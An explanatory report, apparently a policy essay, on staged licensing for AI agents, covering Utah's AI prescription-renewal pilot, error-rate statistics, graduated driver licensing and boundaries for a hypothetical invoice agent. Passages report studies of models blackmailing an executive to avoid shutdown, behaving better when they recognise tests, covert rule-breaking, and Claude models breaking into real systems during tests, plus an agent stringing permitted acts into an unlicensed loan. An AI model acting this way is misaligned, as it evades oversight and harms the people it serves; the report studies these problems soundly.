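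### The medical board's call for suspension

In a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories said they learned of the agreement only after the system went live, although the parties had signed it more than two months before the launch.

The board objected on medical grounds that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and look for side effects and interactions. Otherwise a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. All 11 signatories are physicians or physician assistants, so they have an interest in keeping this work for clinicians, but they also know better than most people what problems can go unnoticed in a routine refill.

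The state refused the next day. The heads of the Division and the AI office replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still approved every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They invited the board to examine the results and help assess new proposals. They also complained that the board had produced its letter outside a public meeting, against the intent of the state's open-meetings law.

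The reply is a good reason not to stop phase one, when the AI could not send a renewal to a pharmacy without a physician. It doesn't address the board's concern about the later phases, when a physician would see the case after the renewal or not at all. The agreement requires patients to see a clinician after a "limited number" of refills but doesn't specify the number, which largely determines how long an outdated treatment could continue.

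The board may also have compared the AI with a standard that many doctors don't meet. The state pointed out in May that covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue without much review of recent tests. Utah already lets pharmacists supply an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. If the usual alternative is a hurried approval with little review, an AI that asks eight sets of questions could well be safer.

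But doctors also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a critique in the journal JAMA Health Forum. An AI could make every renewal decision correctly and still leave a patient's unrelated cancer undiscovered for another year, and none of the agreement's measures would detect this.

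### Whether the AI needs the patient's records

Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but it doesn't reliably show that their kidneys have since got worse. On 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) published a memorandum on whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's full medical record. The office considered three options:

- **Require it.** The AI could renew a drug only if it had the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment.
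- **Encourage it.** Doctronic would have to recommend sharing the record or booking the appointment, and note the reason if the patient declined.
- **Leave the pilot as it was.**

The office chose encouragement over a strict rule, arguing that a strict rule might exclude many of the people who would gain most from the service. By one estimate, about 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider. The office also argued that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without a full record.

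Two of its other reasons are weaker. One was that a physician already checked every renewal, but that stops once a drug group reaches phase two, when the missing record would start to matter most. The other was that the drug list already left out the medicines for which a full record is most useful. Yet the list included certain blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone, and the same memorandum proposed that patients on those blood thinners should have current lab results on file before a renewal and that patients on chlorthalidone should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. A better rule would require records or recent tests for the drugs that need them and encourage record-sharing for the rest, which is roughly what the memorandum's detailed proposals imply.

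Under those proposals, the AI would ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding, planned operations and other risks before each refill, and send any positive answer to a physician. The first refill would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90. The AI could not renew short, tapering courses of steroids.

The memorandum also found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Its FAQ now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance covering AI or insure themselves. The original agreement required only adequate financial resources.

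### The independent review and the present phase

When the JAMA Health Forum critique appeared in March, Utah had no plans for an independent evaluation. By August the office had begun one, according to Fierce Healthcare. The Utah Department of Commerce later announced a partnership with third-party evaluators, along with new clinical pilots. The five-month figures came before any independent evaluation. If outside physicians judged a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers, their findings could still differ considerably from those figures.

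The pilot was in phase one when its status was last reported, in August. Its initial 12-month term ended in October 2026. In late November, the office's FAQ still described any continuation as the office's decision and listed no extension or move to phase two. The term had begun when the parties signed, more than two months before the service opened. Starting the term with the first patient would have given the state more evidence before it had to decide on an extension.

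Federal law poses a separate risk because Utah could waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either. The Food and Drug Administration had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, but this is less secure than a waiver because the agency could change its position. The FAQ mentions no federal action or lawsuit against the pilot since then, though the state might not announce one there.

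### What the pilot has tested

The slow first phase gave critics time to get the terms changed before the AI could act alone. Utah removed two drugs, began counting cases by drug group, tightened the rules on liability and arranged an outside review. If it had allowed unsupervised renewals from the first day, the AI would have renewed patients' prescriptions under the original terms while officials found these problems. This is fairly strong evidence for starting under supervision. It is also a reason to consult the medical board earlier, since doctors and pharmacists raised several of the drug problems as soon as they saw the list.

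The pilot has provided much less evidence about promotion. Phase one can't show what happens when patients learn which answers get a quick renewal, or when no physician is there to catch a missed question. Even 250 clean cases in each drug group would be too few to rule out a rare but serious harm.

The lighter checks in phase three could also miss fairly common mistakes. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 renewals in a month and 10 of them are wrong. If physicians review a random 5%, they have about a 40% chance of seeing even one mistake. Reviewing 10% raises the chance to about 65%. Physicians could do better by reviewing a larger share of the renewals for blood thinners and other drugs for which an error would be serious.

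Demotion is also untested, and the Doctronic agreement has no automatic return to an earlier phase. If the company breaks its obligations, the office can ask for a plan to fix the problem and end the agreement if the plan is inadequate. The office can also amend the protocol. Utah's later diagnostic pilots do have an automatic return. A severe adverse event or critical failure must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and physicians immediately go back to approving every case. Doctronic's pilot should have the same rule before it enters phase two.

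Patients have praised the system's round-the-clock, multilingual service, but the office said in its three-month update that it had no robust evidence of benefit. Phase one could provide little such evidence, because physicians still had to check each renewal and so saved little time. The pilot would be best justified if more people kept taking the drugs they need, but the agreement's benchmarks measure patient satisfaction and speed instead.

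Utah has moved into harder domains without waiting for Doctronic's AI to finish the easier one. By November it had approved refill pilots for Legion Health and August AI. It had also approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI diagnoses and treats mild acne, and another in which Expect Fitness offers assessments and physiotherapy exercises. The new pilots have tighter limits. For example, two physicians must approve each of the AI's prescriptions at first, and Nolla's AI may prescribe only treatments that go on the skin. But the office had about 40 more proposals to assess when it asked the medical board for help, and each one it approves will need audits, drug lists and decisions about promotion.

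## How much evidence should widen a licence

Utah's threshold of 250 prescriptions per drug group is enough to catch a common fault but not a rare one. If an AI system handles 250 cases without a serious error, its true error rate could still be about 1.2%, or one case in 83. Regulators can use the short formula behind this figure to work out how long a clean record must be to justify a wider licence.

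### The rule of three

Suppose a system makes a serious error in a fraction p of its cases, and an error in one case doesn't affect the chance of an error in the next. The chance of handling one case without a serious error is 1 − p, and the chance of handling n cases in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A regulator can use this to work out which error rates would make a clean record unlikely, usually defined as having less than a 5% chance.

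Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n cases without an error, and statisticians call it the rule of three. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a system needs 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 cases without an error.

| Independent cases | Upper bound with no serious errors | Upper bound with one | Upper bound with none seen, if reviewers miss half |
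|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.47% | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% | 0.02% |

The 1.2% bound means that a system with a higher error rate would make at least one error in 95% or more of such 250-case trials. It is an upper bound rather than an estimate, so a system that makes no errors in 250 cases may well have a much lower rate. Nor does it mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1.2%, because that probability depends on what the regulator had reason to believe before the trial.

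Requiring an error-free trial also fails many good systems. A system twice as safe as the target of one error in 10,000 cases has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without an error, and one ten times as safe still fails about a quarter of the time. A longer trial that allows a few errors is fairer. With 77,500 cases and up to three errors, the regulator gets the same assurance, but the chance of passing rises to 46% for the system twice as safe and 99% for the one ten times as safe. The regulator has to fix the number of cases and allowed errors in advance, or a maker could keep extending the trial until its system passed by luck.

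### Hundreds of millions of miles

The rule is demanding for driving, where the error is a death. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the American death rate in 2013 of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the rule requires without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

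That would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. To have an 80% chance of proving that they were 20% better, the same cars would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. The smaller the improvement, the more miles it takes to prove, so no test programme can give a regulator proof of a small one.

The human benchmark also changes. Kalra and Paddock noted that the death rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994 and thought better vehicles might lower it further, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds no improvement since 2014 and puts the rate for 2022 at about 1.34. At that rate, 224 million miles would be enough, so worse human driving has made the test easier to pass.

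Robotaxi fleets are now much larger than the 100 cars in RAND's example, and Waymo can cover such distances far sooner than the example suggests. But it does so by carrying passengers, after regulators have let it onto the road. Miles on this scale can therefore justify keeping or widening a permission, but not granting the first one.

Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended simulation, tests of particular scenarios, and pilots under rules designed to change as evidence arrived. The software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, thinks their conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence of safety is how far a car has driven without an accident. A regulator that also has good test results can reasonably accept fewer miles, but it must then decide how much to trust the tests.

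### Learning from smaller crashes

Researchers can learn sooner by counting less serious events, which happen more often. At the 2013 American rates, a fleet must drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, to show that it matches human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts a study in which Waymo's researchers compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers over 7.1 million miles. They found that the driverless cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, but that distance could show almost nothing about deaths.

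The required mileage falls further if every minor contact counts as a crash. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) discusses an estimate that human ride-hail drivers crash once every 15,414 miles. By the rule of three, about 46,000 miles without a crash would be enough to show that a system does at least as well, slightly less than California's 50,000-mile minimum for each stage of testing. The same estimate puts crashes with a meaningful risk of injury at one every 85,027 miles, which raises the requirement to about 255,000 miles. According to the paper, some of the assumptions behind the estimate make human drivers look worse than they are.

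This approach works only if minor crashes predict serious ones. For human drivers they do to some extent, because drink and inattention cause both. In an automated car, the two may have different causes. The car could avoid nearly every scrape in a car park and still have a rare fault that makes it drag a pedestrian, as Cruise's car did. The invoice agent has the same problem. Misread dates and payments to thieves have different causes, so a low rate of misread dates is poor evidence that the agent will rarely pay thieves. A regulator should count minor errors in place of serious ones only where there is some reason to think they have the same cause.

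### What breaks the calculation

All these figures assume independent cases. Suppose the invoice agent pays 1,000 invoices from 20 suppliers, and each supplier always uses the same layout. If the agent either reads a layout correctly or doesn't, the record contains 20 tests rather than 1,000, and the upper bound is about 14% of layouts instead of 0.3% of invoices. Most real cases fall between these extremes. If invoices from the same supplier are only mildly correlated, at 0.1, the 1,000 invoices count as about 170 independent ones and the bound is 1.8%. Utah's count of prescriptions has this weakness because one patient can account for several.

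Promotion can also bring harder cases. Suppose 1% of invoices in the first stage are difficult, perhaps because the supplier has changed its bank details, and the share rises to 20% after promotion. The agent's clean record of 1,000 invoices included only 10 difficult ones, which is consistent with an error rate as high as 26% on difficult invoices. The agent could then get about 5% of all its payments wrong after promotion, 17 times the bound that its record seemed to support. The remedy is to count difficult cases separately and send the agent more of them while a clerk is still checking its work.

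A third weakness is that reviewers miss errors. If clerks notice only half of the serious errors, every bound doubles, and 30,000 apparently clean cases support a limit of one in 5,000. A regulator can measure how many errors the clerks catch by planting some in their queue. If they catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the agent needs about 50,000 apparently clean cases to support a limit of one in 10,000. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, but nobody knows exactly how hard those are.

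More cases can compensate for careless reviewers or similar invoices. They can't compensate for a change in the system itself.

### Updates and changes approved in advance

Strictly speaking, a track record is evidence only about the software version that produced it. If the invoice agent handles 10,000 payments a month and its maker updates it monthly, no version will ever reach 30,000 payments. A regulator that restarted the count after every update would have to either block updates, leaving known security holes unpatched, or never widen the agent's licence. California goes to the other extreme by letting a driverless-car company replace its software without amending its permit.

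One compromise is to run the new version on the old cases. Suppose the old version handled 30,000 invoices correctly and the new one gives the same answer on all but 150. Reviewers need to check only those 150. This works well for invoices, where the agent's answer on one doesn't affect the next, and much less well for a conversation with a patient, where a different first question changes the rest of the conversation. The maker must also keep the old invoices out of the new version's training data, or the agent may reproduce memorised answers.

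The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses another method, which the British healthcare commissioners also considered. It can approve a medical device together with a plan for changing it, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress expressly gave it this power in 2022, and the agency's final guidance for AI devices followed in December 2024. The plan has three parts:

- **The changes.** The manufacturer lists the specific modifications it intends to make.
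- **The protocol.** It explains what data it will use, how it will retrain and test the device, what results the new version must achieve and how it will release the update.
- **The impact assessment.** It sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will control the risks.

The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and keeps the device within its intended use. Significant changes outside the plan normally need a new review.

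For the invoice agent, a plan might allow the maker to retrain the part that reads new layouts. Each new version would have to pass a test on 5,000 unseen invoices, including 500 with hidden instructions, and then run for a week with 5% of customers before the rest received it. The plan would not cover adding the power to negotiate loans.

The method suits small, predictable changes better than the change that matters most for AI agents, which is the replacement of the general-purpose model inside them. When a developer replaces that model, the agent's maker can't list in advance what will be different. The maker can still commit to a set of tests, but the new model may fail in ways that tests designed around the old one don't cover. The agent should therefore usually return to supervision for a while, even if the new model scores better.

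### What graduated driver licensing has shown

Graduated licensing for young drivers is the one staged scheme that researchers have studied at scale. Cochrane's *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, a systematic review, covers 34 studies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia, all of which reported fewer crashes. Among 16-year-olds, the number of crashes per head of population fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year, and the number of injury crashes per head fell by a median of 21%. Each median comes from only five studies, and the review's searches ended in 2009. The programmes differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results or identify which restrictions worked best.

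The most important complication came two years after those searches, in a study by Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall of fatal crashes in every American state from 1986 to 2007. They compared periods when a state restricted both night driving and passengers with periods when it had no such scheme. The State of Connecticut (2011) published a summary of the results.

| Age | Fatal crash involvement under strong schemes | 95% confidence interval |
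|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26% lower | 35% to 16% lower |
| 17 | 9% lower | 17% lower to 1% higher |
| 18 | 12% higher | 1% to 23% higher |
| 19 | 5% higher | 2% lower to 13% higher |
| 16 to 19 together | 3% lower | 8% lower to 3% higher |

The fall at 16 is large and clear. The rise at 18 is less certain, since its interval only just excludes no change. But more 18-year-olds than 16-year-olds are in fatal crashes to begin with, so a smaller percentage rise at 18 can cancel much of the gain at 16. Masten's doctoral dissertation, *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems* (2011), estimated a net reduction of 544 fatal crash involvements, but the combined result for all four ages is also compatible with no benefit.

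*Graduated driver licensing and teen traffic fatalities* (Dee, Grabowski and Morrisey, 2005), however, found no rise in deaths at older ages and at least 5.6% fewer deaths among people aged 15 to 17, using state data from 1992 to 2002. The data may have ended too early to show a rise, because most American schemes began after 1996 and few of the teenagers they covered had reached 18 by 2002.

One explanation for the rise is that some teenagers wait until 18, when the restrictions usually end, to get a licence. KBIA, a Missouri radio station, reported that an 18-year-old can often skip the stages and get a licence within weeks. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* mentions the same theory but notes that little reliable data existed on when young people get their licences. If the theory is right, a staged scheme can lead some people to start driving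 with less supervised practice than they would have had without it. AI firms could similarly avoid a licence by calling an agent an "assistant" or by launching first in a domain that doesn't require one.

### Whether restriction teaches

A restriction can reduce crashes by making people better drivers or by keeping them off the road. *Fatalities down sharply as 16-year-olds drive less* (Johns, 2014) describes how Motao Zhu and colleagues separated the two effects by combining crash records with surveys of how far teenagers drove. Among 16-year-olds, fatal crashes fell by about 35%, half because they drove less and half because they crashed less per mile. The 17% fall among 17-year-olds came entirely from driving less. There was little change among 18-year-olds.

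Even the fall in crashes per mile at 16 doesn't prove that teenagers learned to drive better. A teenager who isn't allowed to drive at night or with friends in the car drives safer miles, and would crash less per mile without having learned anything. If the restrictions had taught much, some benefit should have lasted until 18.

*Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* found 30% fewer fatal crashes among people aged 15 to 17 in states with good laws than in states with poor ones. But it found no separate effect from longer learner permits or more practice hours after accounting for teenagers getting their licences later.

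The best recent evidence for driver training comes from Ohio, which requires applicants under 18 to have eight hours of professional lessons, 50 hours of practice and a permit for six months. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed more than 120,000 new drivers for a year. Drivers licensed at 16 had 130 crashes per 1,000, compared with 180 for those licensed at 18, who were exempt from the requirements. Adjusting for local income, education and test performance narrowed the gap to 19%.

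This suggests that training helps, but the study had no mileage data, and teenagers who wait until 18 may differ in ways that census figures don't capture. Drivers who started between 21 and 24, who were also exempt, crashed about as rarely as the trained 16-year-olds. AAA Foundation (2017) found instead that people licensed at 16, 17 and 18 crashed about equally often for the first few months, after which the 18-year-olds improved faster.

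If the stages also apply to older beginners, people can't avoid them by waiting until 18. Queensland's 2007 reforms covered new drivers up to 25 and required 100 hours of supervised practice. In *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*, Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues (2018) found that crashes among drivers with provisional licences then fell by 9.3% a year. Crashes among fully licensed drivers aged 25 to 29 fell by 6.7% a year over the same period, so the reforms can account for only part of the improvement. The difference was smaller for deaths and serious injuries, which fell by 3.6% a year among provisional drivers and 2.4% among the fully licensed group.

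Northern Ireland began a graduated licensing scheme for new learners of any age on 1 October 2026, according to 4ni's *Kimmins Meets St Colman's Students Ahead Of Graduated Driver Licensing Launch* (2026). Newly qualified drivers must display an R plate for two years and accept limits on night driving and passengers (nidirect, *Graduated Driver Licensing for newly qualified drivers*, 2026). The scheme is too new to have results, but it could become a good test of whether the benefit remains when learners cannot avoid the stages by waiting until they are older.

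Britain has meanwhile tested training young drivers without restricting their driving. *Driver2020 Summary of Findings* (Helman and Weekley, 2025) describes a randomised trial of five voluntary measures for drivers aged 17 to 24, including a practice logbook, hazard training and classroom lessons. More than 28,000 people signed up, according to the Department for Transport (2025). None of the measures reduced the collisions that drivers reported in their first year. Participants had little or no incentive to use them, so the trial is better evidence against voluntary schemes than against training.

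Overall, restricting new drivers prevents crashes while the restrictions last, but there is little evidence that it makes them better drivers. Fixed software doesn't learn from practice, so a restricted stage has to be justified by the evidence it produces. Graduated driver licensing offers little guidance on how to do that, because learners mostly advance by waiting out a fixed period and passing a test, rather than by reaching a measured crash rate.

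### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models behave better when they think they are being tested, much as a teenager drives more carefully with an examiner in the car. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues put models in charge of a fictional company's email and gave them a motive to blackmail an executive who planned to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it stated that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test.

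The researchers did not control which belief the model stated, so something else about those runs could explain part of the gap. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen, Evgenia Nitishinskaya and colleagues, provides stronger evidence. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But when they altered the model's written reasoning to change how aware it was of being tested, it misbehaved less when more aware and more when less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

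In 2025, models were already fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues gave models transcripts of both and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on transcripts of chats. Current models are much more capable and may well do better.

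These experiments used contrived temptations that an invoice agent will rarely meet, but they still show a problem with the rule of three that more cases can't fix. If an agent behaves differently when a clerk must approve each payment, 30,000 error-free payments under supervision put an upper limit on its error rate only while it is supervised.

A supervised stage can be designed to give the agent fewer signs that it is being supervised. The agent could use the same "pay" command at every stage, while separate software holds the payment for a clerk, so that nothing the agent sees reveals whether anyone will check. After promotion, clerks could keep reviewing a random sample without alerting the agent, and the regulator could compare the sample's error rate with that of the supervised stage. A marked rise would be a reason for demotion, whether the agent had recognised the supervision or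 the invoices had become harder.

### Rules for promotion and demotion

Few published schemes for AI agents specify exactly what moves a system up or down. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) tries to do so with its graduated autonomy framework. Weber and Taneja work for Pheo, a company that develops this kind of system. Their framework places each skill separately in one of four states. The agent first only observes, then drafts in isolation, then prepares work that a person must approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

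After the observation period, an agent can be promoted only if people are correcting it less often than they were three review periods earlier and the correction rate is below a ceiling. If there is an automatic quality score, enough of the agent's outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion. Demotion happens automatically if the correction rate exceeds a separate limit or the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar, and the agent then has to qualify again from the start of that step.

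| Scheme | To gain autonomy | To lose autonomy | Numerical thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Corrections low and falling, plus a person's approval | Automatic, at a separate limit | Left to the user |
| ExxonMobil | Reviewers accept the risk | Reviewers decide | None |
| Utah's diagnostic pilots | Agreement with physicians and no missed mandatory stops | Automatic after a severe event | 95% agreement |

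ExxonMobil's approach relies most on judgement. Zheng and colleagues say its data-repair agent could move beyond giving advice as the company gets better at undoing mistakes, or be restricted again if conditions change, but they set no error rate for either change. That may suit a company that bears most of the loss itself, but a regulator needs numerical thresholds to treat competing firms alike.

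Weber and Taneja's rules have two flaws that a regulator should avoid copying. First, they require corrections to fall before an agent is promoted, so an agent that has needed none for three periods can't advance, because zero is not lower than zero. Second, people step in only for exceptions in the final state, which leaves few corrections to count, so a badly performing agent may never reach the demotion limit. Continued random review would fix this second flaw.

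The paper recognises that few corrections may mean the reviewer is careless, and recommends planting errors to check. But its trial doesn't test the promotion rules. The trial used an AI judge and 40 to 60 prompts in each comparison. Average quality fell from 0.957 to 0.930 when the topic changed, and recovered when the system switched methods. The paper reports no confidence intervals, and a difference that small could easily be noise.

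The separate limit for demotion is the framework's best feature. Suppose clerks check 500 of the invoice agent's payments in each period, and promotion requires corrections to no more than 1%, or five payments. An agent whose true rate is exactly 1% will exceed five in about 38% of periods through bad luck. If the same limit applied to demotion, the agent would move back and forth between stages with no change in its performance. With a demotion limit of 2%, or ten payments, it would be demoted through bad luck in only about 1.4% of periods. If its true rate rose to 3%, it would still have an 88% chance of demotion in the first period.

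A serious error should trigger suspension on much less evidence than promotion required. An agent may need 30,000 clean payments to show that it pays a thief less than once in 10,000. If it then pays a thief within its first 500 payments after promotion, the regulator shouldn't wait for thousands more to confirm the problem, because an agent that met the target would have only about a 5% chance of failing so soon. Suspending the agent during an investigation would do less harm than leaving a faulty one running.

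But that trigger must account for volume. Across several hundred companies, the agent might make 100,000 payments a month. At one error in 10,000, it would pay about ten thieves a month while performing as well as the licence required. If a single error triggered demotion, the agent would be demoted every month. For a high-volume agent, the regulator could instead set the limit at 17 payments to thieves a month, which an agent at the target rate would exceed only about 1% of the time. It could keep the single-error trigger for harms that no licence should treat as routine, such as a death.

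## Whether a boundary can hold a general-purpose system

Rules for promotion and demotion depend on somebody being able to tell when an AI agent has left its domain. For a car this is often easy, at least for limits on place and hours, which can be checked with a map and a clock. An agent's domain depends much more on the purpose and effects of its acts. A £400 payment from the invoice agent to a supplier is inside the agent's domain if it settles a real invoice and outside if it is a bribe or a loan, even though the transfer looks the same to the bank in each case.

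A boundary is harder to hold around a general-purpose model because the model can attempt almost any task. A robotaxi that leaves its district is still only driving, but the model inside the invoice agent could also draft a contract or write a computer program. Its maker's instructions and the software around it keep it to invoices. Instructions work only if the model interprets them correctly and follows them, but the model can't make a payment if the software gives it no command for doing so. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends that, where possible, the system rather than an instruction should enforce human approval, because a model may "forget" an instruction or somebody may bypass it.

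### What the agent can reach

The firmest limits are on the tools and data an agent can use. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rate this access separately from autonomy. They keep Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy and add five levels of "agency", meaning what a system can perceive and affect.

| Agency level | What the system can do | The invoice agent at that level |
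|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work on the text it receives | Summarises an invoice that a clerk pastes in |
| 2 | Use safe local tools | Checks the arithmetic and flags missing dates |
| 3 | Read outside sources without changing them | Looks up the supplier in a company register |
| 4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo | Drafts a payment that a clerk can edit |
| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo | Sends the payment |

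On this scale, an agent that can send payments is at level 5 even if a clerk must approve each one, because approval doesn't make a payment any easier to undo. An agent that can only draft payments is at level 4, and it is safer because it has no way to send money if the approval step fails.

Safin and Balta argue that a system with more autonomy should usually have less agency, because people will catch fewer of its mistakes. For example, an agent that reads new legislation and posts summaries could run almost unsupervised because it can't alter any official record. They see the highest barriers for systems with a lot of both. The invoice agent comes close to this at its second stage, and only its short list of suppliers and £500 limit make the combination reasonable. Their diagram of the trade-off has no numbers, so a regulator can't use it to set a limit.

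Tool limits are weaker when the tools are broad. An agent can use the same email command to confirm a delivery date, reveal a trade secret or promise to buy a lorry. A web browser is broader still. As IMDA points out, an agent that operates a computer can do anything a person could do with that computer and browser. A list of tools then does little to define the domain, so the limits have to be set in the systems the agent visits. For instance, the customer could give the agent a bank login that can pay only listed suppliers, and let only a clerk edit that list.

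### Caps, identity and logs

A spending cap is easy to enforce because software only has to compare two numbers, but the cap has to apply to the right total. With a limit of £500 per payment and 200 suppliers, the invoice agent could send £100,000 in a day by paying each supplier once. It could also pay a £2,000 bill in four parts. A daily cap of £5,000 for each customer would prevent the £100,000 loss and limit how much the agent could pay by splitting bills. But if 400 companies ran the agent, one faulty update could cause it to send out £2 million in a day, so the regulator should also require the maker to monitor the total across all its customers.

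A spending cap limits the size of a loss but not what the money is used for, so it would not prevent a £300 bribe. It also does not settle who bears the loss from a faulty purchase, which the law firm Pinsent Masons says is still unclear. The firm adds that British rules for confirming a customer's identity assume that a person starts each payment.

IMDA also advises giving each agent its own identity and login and recording everything it does. If the invoice agent uses a clerk's password, the bank can't tell which of them is paying. A separate login lets the bank apply stricter limits to the agent, and lets the customer demote it immediately by cancelling the login, without locking out the clerk.

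Logs are less useful for policing what the agent's payments are for. They show that the agent paid £480 to a furniture supplier, but somebody has to read the surrounding emails to find out why. At 100,000 payments a month and two minutes each, that would take about 21 full-time staff. The regulator could let a second AI system read the logs and send suspicious cases to people. This is sensible, but the boundary then depends partly on the second system's judgement. Reviewing logs also catches an improper payment only after the money has gone.

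### Approval for acts that nobody can undo

One response is to require a person's approval before any irreversible act. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, which stop the agent at a fixed step every time, from escalations, in which the agent decides that it needs help. Escalations interrupt people less, but they enforce a domain weakly because an agent that doesn't realise it has crossed the boundary won't stop. The invoice agent needs a checkpoint for payments over £500 and can use escalation for invoices that merely look odd.

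Reversible acts are also hard to identify. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious an error would be, whether anybody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer. It diagnoses another 30%, but an engineer must approve the fix. It is barred from handling the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

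The first group contains password resets and requests for access, which Dayos classes as fully reversible. An engineer can cancel access that the agent should not have granted, but by then an impostor may have copied confidential files, which nobody can undo. Only the person who made the request confirms the agent's action, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. Dayos may well have other protections against impostors, but a regulator still has to ask what somebody could do before an action is reversed, as well as whether it can be reversed.

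### Boundaries that depend on what a model believes

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

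Two boundaries failed here. The tests should have had no route to real systems, a barrier that would have worked whatever the models believed. Without it, the only protection left was the models' own sense of whether the systems were real, and telling them they were in a simulation made that protection counterproductive. Breaking into a simulated company harms nobody, so a model that accepts that it is in a simulation has little reason to hold back.

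These models were attacking systems because their testers had asked them to, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often an office agent would leave its domain. But the same kind of mistake could easily happen in an office. Suppose the maker of the invoice agent tests an update on invented invoices and tells the agent that no money will move, but somebody has left the live bank account connected. The agent could pay every invented supplier while following its instructions exactly. The maker could prevent this by connecting a test account with no money in it, but not by wording the instructions better.

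Experiments on evaluation awareness suggest that some models behave better when they classify a setting as a test, but these models did damage partly because they classified the setting as artificial. In both cases the regulator would be relying on the model's guess about whether the setting is real, which nobody else controls. Makers should train models to treat a setting as real when in doubt, but only as a backup to other safeguards.

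A licence could require the maker to test the barrier. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. For the invoice agent, an inspector could order a payment to an unlisted account and see whether the bank refuses it. The maker would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the configuration, since the change could remove the barrier.

The disclosures have also drawn attention from Britain's Information Commission, which enforces data-protection law. Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents* that the commission has questioned Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents. As of 8 October it had found nobody in breach. Its director of technology regulation said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

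### When permitted acts combine

Even if every barrier works, an agent can do something forbidden by combining permitted actions. Suppose the invoice agent's payments licence lets it pay established suppliers up to £500 an invoice, and a second licence, for correspondence, lets it answer suppliers' emails and arrange orders and deliveries. A useful furniture supplier that is running out of cash writes to ask for help, and the agent tries to keep it in business.

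| What the agent does | Correspondence licence | Payments licence |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the supplier to send four invoices of £500 for future orders | Permitted, as a message about orders | Does not apply |
| Pays the four invoices | Does not apply | Permitted, as each is within the limit and the supplier is established |
| Agrees that the supplier can return £2,100 in six months if it can't deliver | Permitted, as a message about deliveries | Does not apply |

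The customer has now lent £2,000 to a struggling business for £100 in interest, although neither licence covers lending. A licence for the underlying model wouldn't prevent this either, because the agent needed no dangerous ability to make the loan.

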